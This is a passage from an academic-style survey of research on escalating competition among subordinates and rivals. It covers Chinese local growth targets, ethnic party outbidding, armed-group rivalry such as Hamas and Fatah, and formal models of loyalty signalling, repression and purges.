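Jia and colleagues suggest that top politicians trust leaders connected to them not to oust them, so they can safely promote the able ones. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018), in *Does Performance Matter?*, propose that growth matters more for promotion at lower levels of government, which lets the rulers reward growth without advancing potentially disloyal rivals. But the evidence from lower levels is mixed. Landry, in *The Political Management of Mayors in Post-Deng China*, had found that a city's economic performance made little difference to its mayor's career between 1990 and 2000.

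### Why each level sets a higher target

Each level of Chinese government announces a growth target, starting with the centre and working downwards. Since the reforms, these targets have been guidelines rather than orders, yet each level usually sets a higher target than the level above it. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) calls this "top-down amplification" and attributes it to each level trying to make its subordinates compete harder.

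Their model adapts Tullock's contest. An official's chance of promotion is that official's share of the total score, and the superior's target affects the scores. In a simple case,

score = 1 + growth − target

Suppose two mayors achieve growth of 10% and 8%. With a target of 5%, their scores are 6 and 4, so the first mayor has a 60% chance of promotion. With a target of 8%, their scores are 3 and 1, so the first mayor's chance is 75%. The same difference in growth affects promotion more when the target is higher, so officials work harder even if nobody punishes them for missing the target.

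A superior can't keep raising the target, because officials may give up. If k equally placed officials compete for one promotion, each has a 1/k chance of winning. With the prize of 10 and the effort cost of e²/2 from the earlier tournament example, each of 31 contestants has an expected prize of only 0.32, so none will choose an effort above 0.8. With ten contestants, the expected prize is 1 and they will go up to 1.4. If the target requires more effort than this, some officials stop trying and average growth falls. The superior's best target is the one that leaves officials indifferent between meeting it and giving up.

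At that target, raising growth by 1% of its current level (from 10% to 10.1%, for example) raises an official's score by

2k / (k − 1) per cent

This is 2.07% for 31 contestants and 2.22% for ten. The score responds more strongly only if the target is higher, so a superior with fewer subordinates sets a higher target. The centre has 31 provinces to motivate, the average province has ten or eleven prefectures, and the average prefecture has eight or nine counties, so targets rise with each step down the hierarchy.

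The number of contestants explains the direction of the change better than its size. If growth is 10%, the simple scoring rule gives a central target of 6.2% and a provincial target of 6.5%, but the actual gap was often two or three percentage points. Li and colleagues note that amplification can also arise if the centre's promotion decisions respond more to growth than the provinces' do, but Landry and colleagues propose the opposite.

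### How much the targets grew

The table shows annual growth targets collected by Li and colleagues. The averages leave out Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, which the central government administers directly.

| Year | Central target | Average provincial target | Average prefectural target | Gap between centre and prefectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12.1% | 5.1 points |
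| 2008 | 8.0% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 5.5 points |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 11.2% | 13.3% | 5.8 points |
| 2013 | 7.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 4.8 points |
| 2014 | 7.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% | 3.1 points |
| 2015 | 7.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% | 1.7 points |

Provinces with more prefectures set lower targets, as the model predicts, but in the five-year plans the raw difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern is clearer if only economically important cities count as serious contestants. Li and colleagues defined these as the smallest group of cities that together produce 70% of a province's output. Each additional city in this group lowered the provincial five-year target by about 0.13 percentage points, so doubling the average number from six to twelve would lower the target from 9.2% to 8.5%.

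The model also implies that targets should rise when growth becomes easier to produce. After the centre began directing money and tax benefits to western China in 2000, western provinces raised their targets by about 11% relative to other provinces.

Another possible explanation is that officials announce high targets to prove their loyalty. But officials give up nothing by making a promise, so they would all promise as much as possible, and the promises would reveal little about their loyalty. In 517 promotion contests among prefectural leaders from 2003 to 2014, Li and colleagues found that faster actual growth improved a leader's chances, but setting a higher target did not. Some officials may still have believed that it would.

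### False figures and real costs

If officials are promoted for reported growth, they can falsify the figures instead of increasing output. *The Mandarin Model of Growth* attributes both unreliable statistics and excessive borrowing to the promotion tournament, because both improve an official's apparent results now and leave the problems for later.

Targets seem to affect real economic activity as well as reported figures, though. Li and colleagues found that a prefectural growth target one percentage point higher was associated with actual growth about half a point higher, after controlling for the previous year's growth. Electricity consumption, which may be harder for officials to falsify, also grew faster in provinces with higher targets. These correlations could partly reflect officials setting higher targets when they expect a good year. Kefan Chen used similar substitutes for official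 output figures and estimated that over 80% of the measured effect of growth targets was real economic activity.

Real activity can be harmful too. Local officials can take farmland from villagers and sell the right to use it to developers, which raises both revenue and measured growth. *Bureaucrat promotion land expropriation and economic performance* (2021) finds that people were 14% more likely to lose land when their local party secretary had one standard deviation fewer rivals for promotion. Many of these seizures were illegal. The finding fits the idea that officials try harder when they have a better chance of promotion.

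### Where the escalation stopped

Between 2004 and 2012, the average prefectural target stayed four to six points above the central target. Each level added its own increase to the target set above it, but there were only a few levels and the increases did not compound from year to year. The excess therefore stayed limited, as it did for the officials who settled at 20 units, instead of escalating indefinitely.

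The gap then shrank, partly at the central leadership's prompting. In May 2014 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for a "New Normal" of modest growth, in which growth would count for less when the party judged local leaders. By 2015 some provinces were setting annual targets below the centre's, which none had done since at least 1997. Officials who believed in growth for its own sake would have had less reason to lower their targets, so the change suggests that local officials were mainly following their superiors' wishes. The speech can't explain the whole change, because targets had already begun to fall in 2013 and the economy was slowing.

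Adding another goal had a more limited effect. In *Minimum Performance Targets, Multitasking, and Incentives*, Cao, Weng and colleagues studied daily air quality in prefectures that had to meet a minimum standard. Air quality worsened significantly once a prefecture was certain to meet its target for the period. Officials who only have to meet a minimum have no reason to outdo each other, but also no reason to keep the air clean after they have met it.

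In Li and colleagues' model, targets have a ceiling because officials can give up. Under the planned economy before 1978, however, targets were binding. In 1958 the centre began assigning most counties targets for grain yields, all of them unrealistically high. In *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, Liu and Zhou (2019) compared counties on either side of the geographic boundaries that determined these targets and found that higher targets led the state to take too much grain from the countryside. A target one standard deviation higher raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per thousand people.

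## Outbidding among ethnic parties and armed groups

Political scientists developed the theory of outbidding to explain why ethnic parties and armed groups so often become more extreme when they compete for public support. The superiors of Chinese officials can change what they reward, as Xi did in 2014, but a public can't issue instructions, and its members want different things.

### How a vague coalition loses to a clear extremist

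The theory begins with Rabushka and Shepsle's *Politics in Plural Societies* (1972). A coalition of several ethnic groups has to unite people who want opposite things, so it stays vague on the ethnic question. A politician from one group then takes a clear, extreme position. If people vote only for parties of their own group, the moderates who lose votes to this rival can't make up the loss with votes from other groups, so they must move toward the rival's position or lose.

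One of Rabushka and Shepsle's cases is Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. In the early 1950s, all the major parties supported *swabhasha*, the use of local languages instead of English in government. The Sinhalese, who made up about 70% of the population, could take this to mean Sinhalese alone, while the Tamils could take it to mean Sinhalese and Tamil. Rabushka and Shepsle treat such a slogan as a lottery, because nobody knows which policy will follow.

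Suppose a Sinhalese voter values a Sinhalese-only policy at 10, equal status for both languages at 0 and a negotiated compromise at 3. A Tamil voter values them at 0, 10 and 3. If both voters think an ambiguous slogan is equally likely to mean Sinhalese-only or equal status, it is worth 5 to each of them, so both prefer it to the compromise. But a clear promise of Sinhalese-only is worth 10 to the Sinhalese voter, and Sinhalese voters can decide an election without Tamil votes.

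S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike, who had left the government in 1951, promised in the 1956 election to make Sinhala the only official language. The ruling United National Party adopted the same policy after the opposition had. It said the change would take two or three years, while Bandaranaike promised it within 48 hours. His alliance won 51 seats and the ruling party kept eight.

Bandaranaike then found it hard to retreat. He agreed to let Tamils use their language for official business in the north and east, but Sinhalese hardliners denounced the agreement, and hundreds of people died in the violence that followed. Rabushka and Shepsle think a later law allowing limited use of Tamil was probably the reason for his assassination in 1959.

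The political scientist Donald Horowitz developed a similar theory in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), but his version doesn't depend on a vague coalition. A leader who makes concessions to another ethnic group can't win that group's votes, but may lose supporters to a more radical rival. According to Zuber's *Beyond outbidding?* (2013), Horowitz assumes that the groups' interests are incompatible, often fundamentally.

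### Why the race should stop at the group's median

Even if nobody votes across ethnic lines, parties that only want votes have no reason to become ever more extreme. Suppose a minority's voters are spread evenly between 40 and 80 on a scale from 0 (no self-government) to 100 (secession), and each votes for the nearest party. A party at 60, the position of the median voter, easily beats a multiethnic party at 40. But a rival at 80 would attract only the voters above 70, a quarter of the group. The voters' opinions limit how extreme the parties become, just as the minister's opinion limited the adviser's harvest forecast.

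Rabushka and Shepsle avoid this difficulty by assuming that everyone in a group wants the same policy and regards the other group's preferred policy as incompatible with it. The median voter is then as radical as everyone else. But once the parties reach that position, they still can't outbid each other on policy. In 1956 both main parties in Ceylon had promised to make Sinhalese the only official language, so they could compete only over who meant it and who would do it sooner.

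Parties need a further reason to go beyond the median, and voters' doubts about their leaders' resolve may provide one. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter made this argument about armed groups in 2006. As Conrad and Greene (2015) describe it in *Competition, Differentiation, and the Severity of Terrorist Attacks*, the public can't tell "zealots", who will defend the cause, from "sellouts", who will betray it. People may therefore support a leader who goes further than they would like, because a sellout would be less willing to do so. Conrad and Greene cite work by Canes-Wrone and Shotts suggesting that voters in peaceful politics favour extreme representatives for much the same reason. Like the long hours that law firms demanded, the signal has to be burdensome enough to deter sellouts, but no more than that.

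Extremists may also abstain if no party is radical enough for them. Anthony Downs, who made the median-voter argument famous in 1957, recognized that this threat could keep parties from converging. But in a two-party race, losing a moderate to the rival hurts a party twice as much as losing an extremist to abstention, because the rival also gains a vote. A party therefore benefits from becoming more radical only if it wins back more than two abstainers for every moderate it loses to the rival, and it will eventually run out of abstainers to win back.

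Finally, voters' views may change. Rabushka and Shepsle describe the elections after 1956 as "the politics of demand generation", in which politicians help to create the demands they then promise to meet. This can make a large difference when voters also doubt their leaders' resolve. Suppose parties must stand 10 points beyond the median to look committed, and the median moves halfway towards them after each election. If the median starts at 60, it moves to 65 and then 70, while the parties move from 70 to 75 and then 80, continuing until they reach the end of the scale. The parties would stop at 70 if voters' views stayed fixed, and would stay at 60 if voters trusted their leaders.

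Demand can also fall, as it did in Ceylon's 1965 election, when the main issues were economic policy and the government's alleged dictatorial behaviour. The winners formed a government with Tamil support, appointed the first Tamil minister since 1956 and announced the first rules for using Tamil in government. The defeated party then revived the language issue, which was prominent again by the 1970 election. Radicalization in Rabushka and Shepsle's own case was therefore interrupted rather than continuous.

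### Ethnic parties that moderated

Later researchers challenged the assumption that voters have a single, fixed ethnic identity. *Ethnic Parties and Democratic Stability* (Chandra 2005) uses the case of India to argue that ethnic parties need not destabilize a democracy if its institutions let people organize around several identities. An Indian voter has a religion, a caste and a language, and each can place the voter in a different majority. A party that becomes more extreme on religion may lose voters who care more about caste. Zuber notes that Chandra contrasts India with the former Yugoslavia, whose institutions favoured one kind of identity over others, which made outbidding more likely.

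Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary (2009), in *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable*, studied the rise in Northern Ireland of the Democratic Unionist Party, which wants to keep Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom, and Sinn Féin, which wants a united Ireland. These parties had seemed the most extreme, and both took votes from more moderate parties, as outbidding theory predicts. But unionist and nationalist voters had moved closer together on the main political issues, which the theory does not predict.

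Mitchell and colleagues use the term "ethnic tribune" for parties that defend their community's identity firmly but are more pragmatic about dividing up resources. Under power-sharing, both communities take part in government, so a voter who wants a compromise may still choose the toughest available negotiator. Doubts about resolve can therefore help a hardline party win votes without making its policies more extreme, so a rise in its vote share is not enough to show outbidding.

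Zuber looked for outbidding in Serbia, where it seemed especially likely. The country had recently emerged from the nationalist rule of Slobodan Milošević, and its electoral rules made it easy to found minority parties, which needed only 1,000 signatures instead of 10,000 and did not have to win 5% of the national vote to enter parliament. By 2010, 42 of the country's 73 registered parties represented minorities. Zuber used 18 interviews with politicians to compare the parties competing for Hungarian and Bosniak votes.

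Outbidding was one of several strategies these parties used, and their choices varied within each minority as well as between the two. Some kept their positions or appealed to a wider electorate. During the two years Zuber studied, no party became more moderate while continuing to appeal only to its own group. Zuber suggests that a party's strategy depends partly on whether it wants office or a particular policy. Two rival Bosniak parties each had a minister in the national government, so both had a reason to avoid demands their partners would reject.

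Zuber (2012) argued that competition within an ethnic group is often nested inside a wider contest with non-ethnic parties. Zuber and Szöcsik (2015), in *Ethnic Outbidding and Nested Competition*, tested this idea with expert ratings of 83 minority parties in 22 European democracies in 2011. Minority parties were more moderate, relative to the average of their party system, where economic issues mattered more. They were more extreme where voters were more divided along ethnic lines, but not in every version of the analysis. In most versions, they were more moderate where the party system was more ethnically divided, the opposite of what Zuber and Szöcsik had expected.

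These results count against the idea that ethnic parties must become extreme, but ratings from a single year can't show why some parties are more moderate than others. Debating the economy may make parties more moderate, or parties that are already moderate may choose to debate it. Economic debate also doesn't easily explain the Northern Ireland case, because *Evolution of party policy and cleavage voting under powersharing in Northern Ireland* finds that votes there hardly depend on people's economic or social views.

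Parties can broaden their appeal and still become more radical. *Is Federalism Conducive to Ethnic Outbidding?* (Zuber, 2021) describes how Catalan parties offered more social policies and defined Catalan identity by territory rather than descent, while becoming more radical about independence. Zuber adds that researchers still lack the data on parties' positions over time needed to test the theory properly.

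### Competition between armed groups

Armed groups outbid each other through attacks that show commitment or capability, as ethnic parties do through extreme promises. Conrad and Greene expect outbidding when at least two groups want to lead the same cause and the public is unsure which of them represents it best. The successful group gains recruits, money and attention, even if its attacks don't advance its political aims.

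Conrad and Greene argue that competition affects the severity of attacks more than their number. Once one group has used ordinary bombings, another gains little by carrying out more of them. It has to do something more shocking to stand out, and because rivals can copy any tactic, groups always have a reason to find a new one. Conrad and Greene also expect a distinctive group to lose less support after a setback, as a firm with a strong brand loses fewer customers when its price rises.

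One study rated terrorist attacks by target and method and found that greater political competition led on average to more severe attacks. Earlier research by Mia Bloom similarly found that the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, used suicide attacks when they had strong competitors and reduced them after defeating their rivals.

Other research suggests competition can lead to restraint. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2025), in *Tug of War*, describe work by Polo and Welsh, who measured competition by how often armed groups attacked each other. As this fighting increased, groups directed a smaller share of their attacks at civilian rather than military targets. A group fighting both the government and a rival may depend more on civilians for food, recruits and information, and so have more to lose by killing them.

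Both findings may be correct, because two groups competing for attention are in a different position from two groups at war with each other. The findings are also based on different measures. If a group that carries out 40 attacks on civilians and 60 on soldiers doubled its attacks on soldiers, the civilian share would fall from 40% to 25%, even though the number of attacks on civilians stayed the same.

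### A model of Hamas and Fatah

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tested outbidding theory much more directly by fitting a model to the rivalry between Hamas and Fatah, the two main Palestinian political movements. Much of the theory developed from this case. Their data run from January 1994 to December 2018.

Each month, both groups decide whether to carry out a terrorist attack. Let s be Fatah's popularity relative to Hamas's, and let a be 1 if a group attacks and 0 if it does not. Apart from random influences, each group's payoff that month is

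payoff = βs + κa

where β is the value of popularity and κ is the cost of an attack. If the theory is right, β should be positive for Fatah and negative for Hamas, which wants s to be low, and κ should be negative for both. On average, next month's popularity is

next s = γ₀ + γ₁s + h × (Hamas attacks) + f × (Fatah attacks)

The two groups each try to pull public opinion towards themselves. The constant γ₀ and the persistence γ₁ describe how popularity changes without attacks. The effects of attacks, h and f, can depend on how popular the groups already are. If attacks win support, h is negative and f is positive.

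A group compares the total value of attacking with that of waiting, including everything it expects to follow. Because the random influences vary from month to month, the model gives a probability rather than a definite choice:

P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(value of waiting − value of attacking))

For example, the group attacks with a probability of 42% if waiting is worth 0.32 more than attacking, and 11% if waiting is worth 2.1 more. Groups in this model value next month's payoff at 99.9% of this month's. A permanent gain in popularity would therefore be worth about 1,000 times its value in a single month, so even a group that cares little about popularity each month may attack to win it.

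Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco measured the groups' relative popularity by combining three regular survey questions about which group Palestinians trusted, supported and planned to vote for. One unit of this measure corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 percentage points in trust. They first estimated how popularity changed after attacks, then searched for the values of β and κ that best explained the timing of the attacks, assuming that each group responded as well as it could to the other.

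| | Hamas | Fatah |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of an attack in a month | 42% | 11% |
| Units of popularity gained after a month with an attack | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.87 to 1.4 |
| Value placed on popularity | Higher | Lower |
| Cost of an attack | Lower | Higher |

Fatah's attacks won more support than Hamas's, perhaps because they were more surprising. Palestinians already expected Hamas to be violent, so they learned little about its commitment from another attack.

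### How competition can reduce violence

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco used the fitted model to calculate what each group would have done if it had expected its rival never to attack. Competition from Hamas made Fatah 34% more violent, raising its monthly probability of attacking by about three percentage points. Most earlier researchers expected this encouragement effect.

Between 1994 and 2001, the years of the Oslo peace process, competition from Fatah made Hamas about 4% less violent. Without it, Hamas would have carried out attacks in two or three more months of that period. Fatah was far more popular at the time and could win support more efficiently, so Hamas had less to gain by competing (the discouragement effect). After 2001, competition from Fatah made Hamas more violent.

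In an article from Caltech, Gibilisco compares the two effects to running with a friend. A runner may speed up to keep pace with a slightly faster friend but may give up if the friend is much faster. The friend can then slow down too. Workers in Lazear and Rosen's tournaments also ease off when a rival is too far ahead.

The effect of making a group more competitive therefore depends on which group it is. If Hamas's attacks became 1% more effective at winning support, its monthly probability of attacking would rise by about 1 percentage point and Fatah's by about 0.1. If Fatah's attacks became 1% more effective, Hamas's probability would fall by about 1 point and Fatah's by about 0.2. Fatah would attack less because it would face less competition from Hamas.

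Most earlier studies looked for a correlation between violence and some measure of competition, such as the number of armed groups. Some found a positive correlation, some a negative one and some none. All three results are consistent with outbidding theory, because competition increases violence if encouragement is stronger, reduces it if discouragement is stronger, and can leave it unchanged if the two cancel out. In the fitted model, raising the cost of attacks for Hamas alone reduces total violence, while raising it for Fatah alone increases total violence. Raising both costs leaves the total unchanged, so a researcher who saw only that result might wrongly conclude that the groups weren't competing.

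Because outbidding theory can fit any correlation, it needs another kind of test. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates could have contradicted the theory, for example by showing that attacks made a group less popular, but they all had the expected signs. The model also explained the attacks better than a model without competition and a model in which each group simply retaliated for the other's attacks. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco acknowledge that these alternatives are rather ad hoc, and their own model does not include the Israeli government as a player.

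The 34% figure is better supported than the 4% figure. Both are comparisons with a hypothetical world, so they depend on the model being right. But the model doesn't explain a cluster of Hamas attacks in the mid-1990s, when Hamas was close to its least popular. These attacks fall within the years of the discouragement effect. Hamas may have been trying to wreck the peace process rather than win support.

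The model is also of little use for studying runaway escalation, because a group can only attack or not attack in a given month. But in a separate check, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco found no sign that attacks became more or less deadly over the 25 years. So even in the classic case of outbidding, rivalry affected how often the groups attacked but did not make their attacks steadily deadlier.

### An audience and a single superior

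These results don't carry over directly to officials competing for a superior's favour, because party leaders and armed groups compete for an audience whose members hold different views. A group can survive on the support of a minority. In the earlier example, the party at 80 lost the election but still won a quarter of the voters, perhaps enough for several seats in parliament. An official whose only superior dislikes extreme measures has no one else to win over.

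A single superior can also stop subordinates from outbidding each other, as Xi did over growth targets, whereas Bandaranaike's hardline supporters turned on him when he tried to compromise. But when a superior gives vague instructions and rarely objects, as Hitler often did, subordinates have to guess what he wants, much as politicians guess what voters want.

The reasons for taking a more extreme position than the audience's also change when the audience is a single superior. The risk that extremists will abstain has no close equivalent. The superior's views can still shift, and may do so faster than an electorate's, especially if ambitious subordinates control what the superior hears. Subordinates face doubts about their personal loyalty, where politicians face doubts about their resolve, and the superior may be able to dismiss or imprison subordinates who fail to dispel those doubts.

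A superior can also influence how evenly matched the rivals are. A public that strongly prefers one group may discourage the other from competing, as Fatah's popularity seems to have discouraged Hamas. A superior who wants subordinates to keep competing can prevent this by favouring whoever has fallen behind.

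## Proving loyalty through repression, and the logic of purges

Even a ruler who can dismiss or kill any subordinate has to work out which ones are loyal. Models of repression and purges describe how subordinates act when they know the ruler is unsure of their loyalty.

### Services, favours and trust

In *The Bureaucracy of Murder Revisited* (1986), the economists Albert Breton and Ronald Wintrobe rejected Adolf Eichmann's defence that he had only obeyed orders. They argued that orders from the top were vague, offices had overlapping duties, and subordinates competed to find ways of carrying out the murder of Europe's Jews. Mixon, Sawyer and Treviño (2004), in *The bureaucracy of murder*, summarize the arrangement as a trade of "informal services" for "informal payments" over time.

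An official who found a quicker way to organize deportations might hope for a promotion or a larger department. No court would enforce such a bargain, so the official had to trust the superior to reward the service. Breton and Wintrobe treat this trust as something both sides build up gradually. Trust among colleagues can instead reduce their output, because it helps them agree to slack.

Wintrobe's analysis of the Third Reich uses economic reasoning, but Volckart (2003) points out in *Bureau Competition and Economic Policies in Nazi Germany, 1933-39* that it contains no explicit model of competition. The analysis explains why officials would take the initiative but gives no way to calculate how far they would go.

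Mixon and colleagues offer what they call "anecdotal/empirical" evidence that subordinates devised their own solutions and that the most creative or efficient of them received dramatic rewards. These careers fit the theory, but to show that the rewards drove the killing, a study would also have to examine officials who had the same opportunities and showed less initiative.

Volckart wrote down the missing model and tested it on four agencies involved in economic policy between 1933 and 1939. If officials compete by serving their superior, their programmes should move steadily closer to what Hitler wanted. But the agencies competed mainly by seizing powers from each other and hoping that Hitler would approve afterwards. In 1934 the organization for food producers tried to take over the grocery trade from the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and one of its officials threatened the grocers' representatives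 with concentration camps. When Hitler turned to Hermann Göring's plan for economic self-sufficiency in 1936, the economics minister, Hjalmar Schacht, did not try to win back his favour with a more radical plan.

Volckart attributes this to Hitler's own habits. Hitler let defeated rivals keep the income from their offices, so they had little need to regain his favor, and he tended to support whoever had grabbed powers most ruthlessly. Volckart also doubts that trust or loyalty held the bargains together, because officials had nobody else to offer their support to. These findings may not apply to the persecution of Jews, where officials had a much clearer idea of what Hitler wanted than in economic policy.

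### What makes an act proof of loyalty

Repression can prove loyalty much as long hours proved keenness in the law firms, because it is harder for a disloyal official than for a loyal one. In *Feather-handed Fascists*, Grau-Vilalta, Vicari and Xamo (2026) use this idea to model officials who carry out political surveillance. Some have credentials that the ruler already trusts. The others may or may not share the regime's aims, and the ruler has to judge them by their work.

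In a simplified version, the ruler gives an official 10 points for each file opened on a suspect in a month. Opening x files burdens a loyal official by x²/2 points and a disloyal one, who dislikes the work more, by x² points. An official the ruler trusts gets another 100 points. A loyal official who doesn't need to prove loyalty opens 10 files, and a disloyal one who has stopped pretending to be loyal opens 5.

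The disloyal official could pretend instead. Opening x files and gaining the ruler's trust is better than opening 5 without it as long as

(x − 5)² < 100

So a loyal official without credentials has to open 15 files to stand out. If a fifth of the officials without credentials are disloyal, the group averages 13. Each trusted official opens only 10, although trusted officials are more loyal on average.

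The required number rises as imitation gets easier and as trust becomes more valuable. If the disloyal official's burden falls to three-quarters of x², the loyal one must open 18 files. If instead losing the ruler's trust means prison, so that having it is worth 400 points, the original 15 becomes 25. But when trust is worth 100 points, the number can't rise above 24, even if disloyal officials find the work no harder than loyal ones do, because a loyal official would then do better to open 10 files and go without the ruler's trust.

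Scott Tyson's *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression* (2018) considers agents who will not repress people without an inducement. In a 2025 presentation, Grau-Vilalta and colleagues describe the paper's rulers as using money and privileges to control agents who don't share their aims. This reluctance is a problem for a ruler who only wants the repression carried out, but it helps a ruler who wants to find out who is loyal.

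Public flattery can also prove loyalty. In *"Nauseating" Displays of Loyalty* (2008), the political scientist Victor Shih argued that ideological campaigns in China help leaders monitor their followers. An official who praises a leader in embarrassing terms loses standing with others, which makes the praise more credible.

Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel (2020) built a formal model of personality cults in which most people find it psychologically distressing to take part if they have to lie. Loyal people find it easy because they mean what they say, but unscrupulous people also find it easy because lying doesn't bother them much. A ruler who promotes the most fervent admirers will therefore promote both kinds, although an unscrupulous official may suit the ruler in some posts.

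A compromising act can also give a superior a hold over a subordinate. In the model of *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little 2021), the threat to release compromising information improves communication between a leader and a subordinate and can make both better off. But the information may leak by accident, and even without a leak, subordinates' reputations may suffer if everyone knows the organization relies on such threats.

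### Officials with something to prove

If officials repress people to prove their loyalty, those whom the ruler distrusts should repress more. Studies of China and Italy both support this prediction. If zeal drove repression instead, the officials with the longest record of commitment should repress the most.

In China's Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957–1959, the authorities denounced 552,877 people as "rightists", many of them professionals and officials who had criticized the party after Mao Zedong invited suggestions. Qian and Bai (2024) found in *Loyalty Signaling, Bureaucratic Compliance, and Variation in State Repression in Authoritarian Regimes* that officials who had worked undercover before the Communists took power prosecuted more people and punished them more harshly. Mao distrusted these officials, partly because nobody could check what they had done in enemy territory.

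In *Regime Consolidation, Bureaucratic Compliance, and Political Control in Modern China*, Qian (2023) compared 27 provinces. An average of 1.18 people per 1,000 were denounced in the twelve provinces whose party leaders had an undercover past, compared with 0.74 in the fifteen whose leaders had fought in the Red Army. The gap was still 40% after Qian adjusted for other differences between the leaders and between the provinces. Larger cities showed a similar pattern.

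Two neighbouring leaders illustrate the difference. Jiang Weiqing of Jiangsu had served under Mao since the 1920s. When Mao asked why he had done nothing about the rightists, Jiang replied that he was himself the boss of Jiangsu's rightists and that Mao should appoint someone else. According to Jiang's memoir, Mao then let him go easy on them. Jiangsu denounced a smaller share of its people than any other province, and Jiang kept his post. Ke Qingshi of Shanghai had been accused in the 1940s of being a double agent. He reportedly told a colleague that prosecuting so many people did no good, but in public he called for unreserved submission to Mao and denounced people he had known for decades. Shanghai denounced the largest share of its people.

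Twenty-seven provinces are a small sample, and Mao did not assign their leaders at random. Qian's data on 544 prominent rightists provide a closer test. Former undercover agents were about 11 percentage points more likely than Red Army veterans to impose forced labour or prison. The gap was about 16 points among officials who had been arrested by the enemy, and whom the party therefore suspected of having changed sides in custody, but close to zero among the rest. This suggests that distrust mattered more than any habit learned in undercover work.

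Grau-Vilalta and colleagues linked the careers of 415 prefects, who governed Fascist Italy's provinces for the central government, to almost 100,000 police files on political suspects. They compared the same provinces under different prefects between 1922 and 1940. Prefects who had joined the Fascist Party before it took power opened about 22% fewer files than those who had never joined voluntarily. That is about seven fewer files a year in a province that averaged 31. Prefects who joined later, when membership already helped a career, showed no clear difference, but there were few of them.

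Early Fascist prefects also had to open fewer files to keep their jobs. A prefect without party credentials had to open about two standard deviations more files than average to be as secure as an early Fascist who opened an average number. Differences in education, experience or ties to the province did not explain this gap. Similarly, in China, the same economic growth raised the promotion chances of connected provincial leaders more than those of unconnected ones.

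Other explanations are possible. The early Fascists may have frightened opponents into hiding, since they seem to have opened more files than their colleagues between 1924 and 1926. Grau-Vilalta and colleagues found little support for this in a further test. The early Fascists may also have been no gentler than their colleagues, but used informal violence that left no files.

Luo and Zakharov's formal model in *Repression with Reputation Concerns* (2025) predicts whom such officials will target. In the model, the ruler sees whom the security services repress, but not whether those people are dangerous. Services that want to look effective therefore repress too many people and concentrate on groups the ruler already suspects. In Italy, Grau-Vilalta and colleagues found that files on working-class people, the most likely opponents of Fascism, accounted for the whole gap in surveillance files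 between prefects who were early Fascists and other prefects. Because those files are part of the total, the result shows who was subject to the extra surveillance but is weaker evidence of why.

Rulers often prefer loyal officials to able ones, and these studies suggest that appointing people of proven loyalty can reduce repression. Repression would fall only if the ruler trusts them, because in the signalling model loyal officials who still have to prove themselves repress the most.

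### How a purge makes people work

A ruler can also learn about subordinates from how well they do their ordinary work. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2019) models a ruler with many subordinates, some of whom share the ruler's aims. Each subordinate chooses how much effort to put into a project, and that effort equals the probability that the project succeeds. The ruler sees only whether each project succeeds, then purges some subordinates and replaces them with newcomers.

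As long as the ruler purges only people who fail, a subordinate's best choice is

effort = v + κ(V + L)

Here v is the value a subordinate personally places on success, V is the value of keeping the post, κ is the share of failed subordinates whom the ruler purges, and L is the harm a purge does to its victim, which could range from a fine to death. Suppose v is 0.25 and V is 0.03 for loyal subordinates, and both are zero for the others. If the ruler purges 89% of those who fail and L is 0.3, loyal subordinates succeed 54% of the time and the others 27%. Failure is therefore evidence of disloyalty, but nearly half of the loyal subordinates also fail.

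The threat of a purge partly reinforces itself. When the ruler purges more of those who fail, everyone works harder, but loyal subordinates increase their effort most because they have more to lose. Those who still fail are then more likely to be disloyal, which gives the ruler a reason to purge even more of them. This feedback stops once the ruler purges everyone who fails.

The table shows the model's solutions for values from Montagnes and Wolton's illustrations. A third of the current subordinates and two-thirds of the available replacements are loyal, and L cannot exceed about 0.72.

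| Harm to each victim (L) | Projects that succeed | Share of failures the ruler purges | Share of successes the ruler purges | Share of all subordinates the ruler purges | Loyal share after the purge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15% | 63% | 0% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.30 | 36% | 89% | 0% | 57% | 58% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 53% |
| 0.58 | 67% | 100% | 0% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 73% | 100% | 9% | 34% | 50% |

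As violence increases, people always put in more effort, but the share of them the ruler purges rises, falls and then rises slightly again. The share falls at intermediate levels of violence because the ruler is already purging everyone who fails, and fewer people are failing.

Extreme violence also makes success a weaker sign of loyalty. When L is 0.1, 72% of those who succeed are loyal. When L is 0.7, only 41% are, because fear makes disloyal people work hard too. An average replacement is then more likely to be loyal than someone who has just succeeded, so the ruler purges even successful people, and no level of performance guarantees safety. This happens only if the replacements are better than the current staff and the ruler loses little enough by using violence and purging.

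The ruler has to commit to the level of violence in advance, for example by building prison camps. Otherwise the threat would not be credible, because harming people after they have done their work uses resources and achieves nothing. Rewards can replace some of the violence, since a promised benefit motivates people in the same way as a threatened loss. But Montagnes and Wolton show that a ruler who can use both rewards and violence may choose more violence than one who can only punish, because motivating people takes fewer resources, which makes it worthwhile to demand much more effort.

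### Stalin's purges and Mao's

Montagnes and Wolton compare the Soviet purges of the 1930s with milder Chinese campaigns between 1947 and 1965. The Chinese campaigns had fairly predictable targets, while in the Soviet Union even enthusiastic obedience did not keep people safe. Yet the shares of party members expelled were similar, at 5% to 22% in the Soviet purges and 9% to 23% in the Chinese ones. This suggests that violent purges are not simply purges that leaders lost control of, since the Soviet ones should then have been larger. The comparison fits the model, but it covers only two countries, which differed in many other ways.

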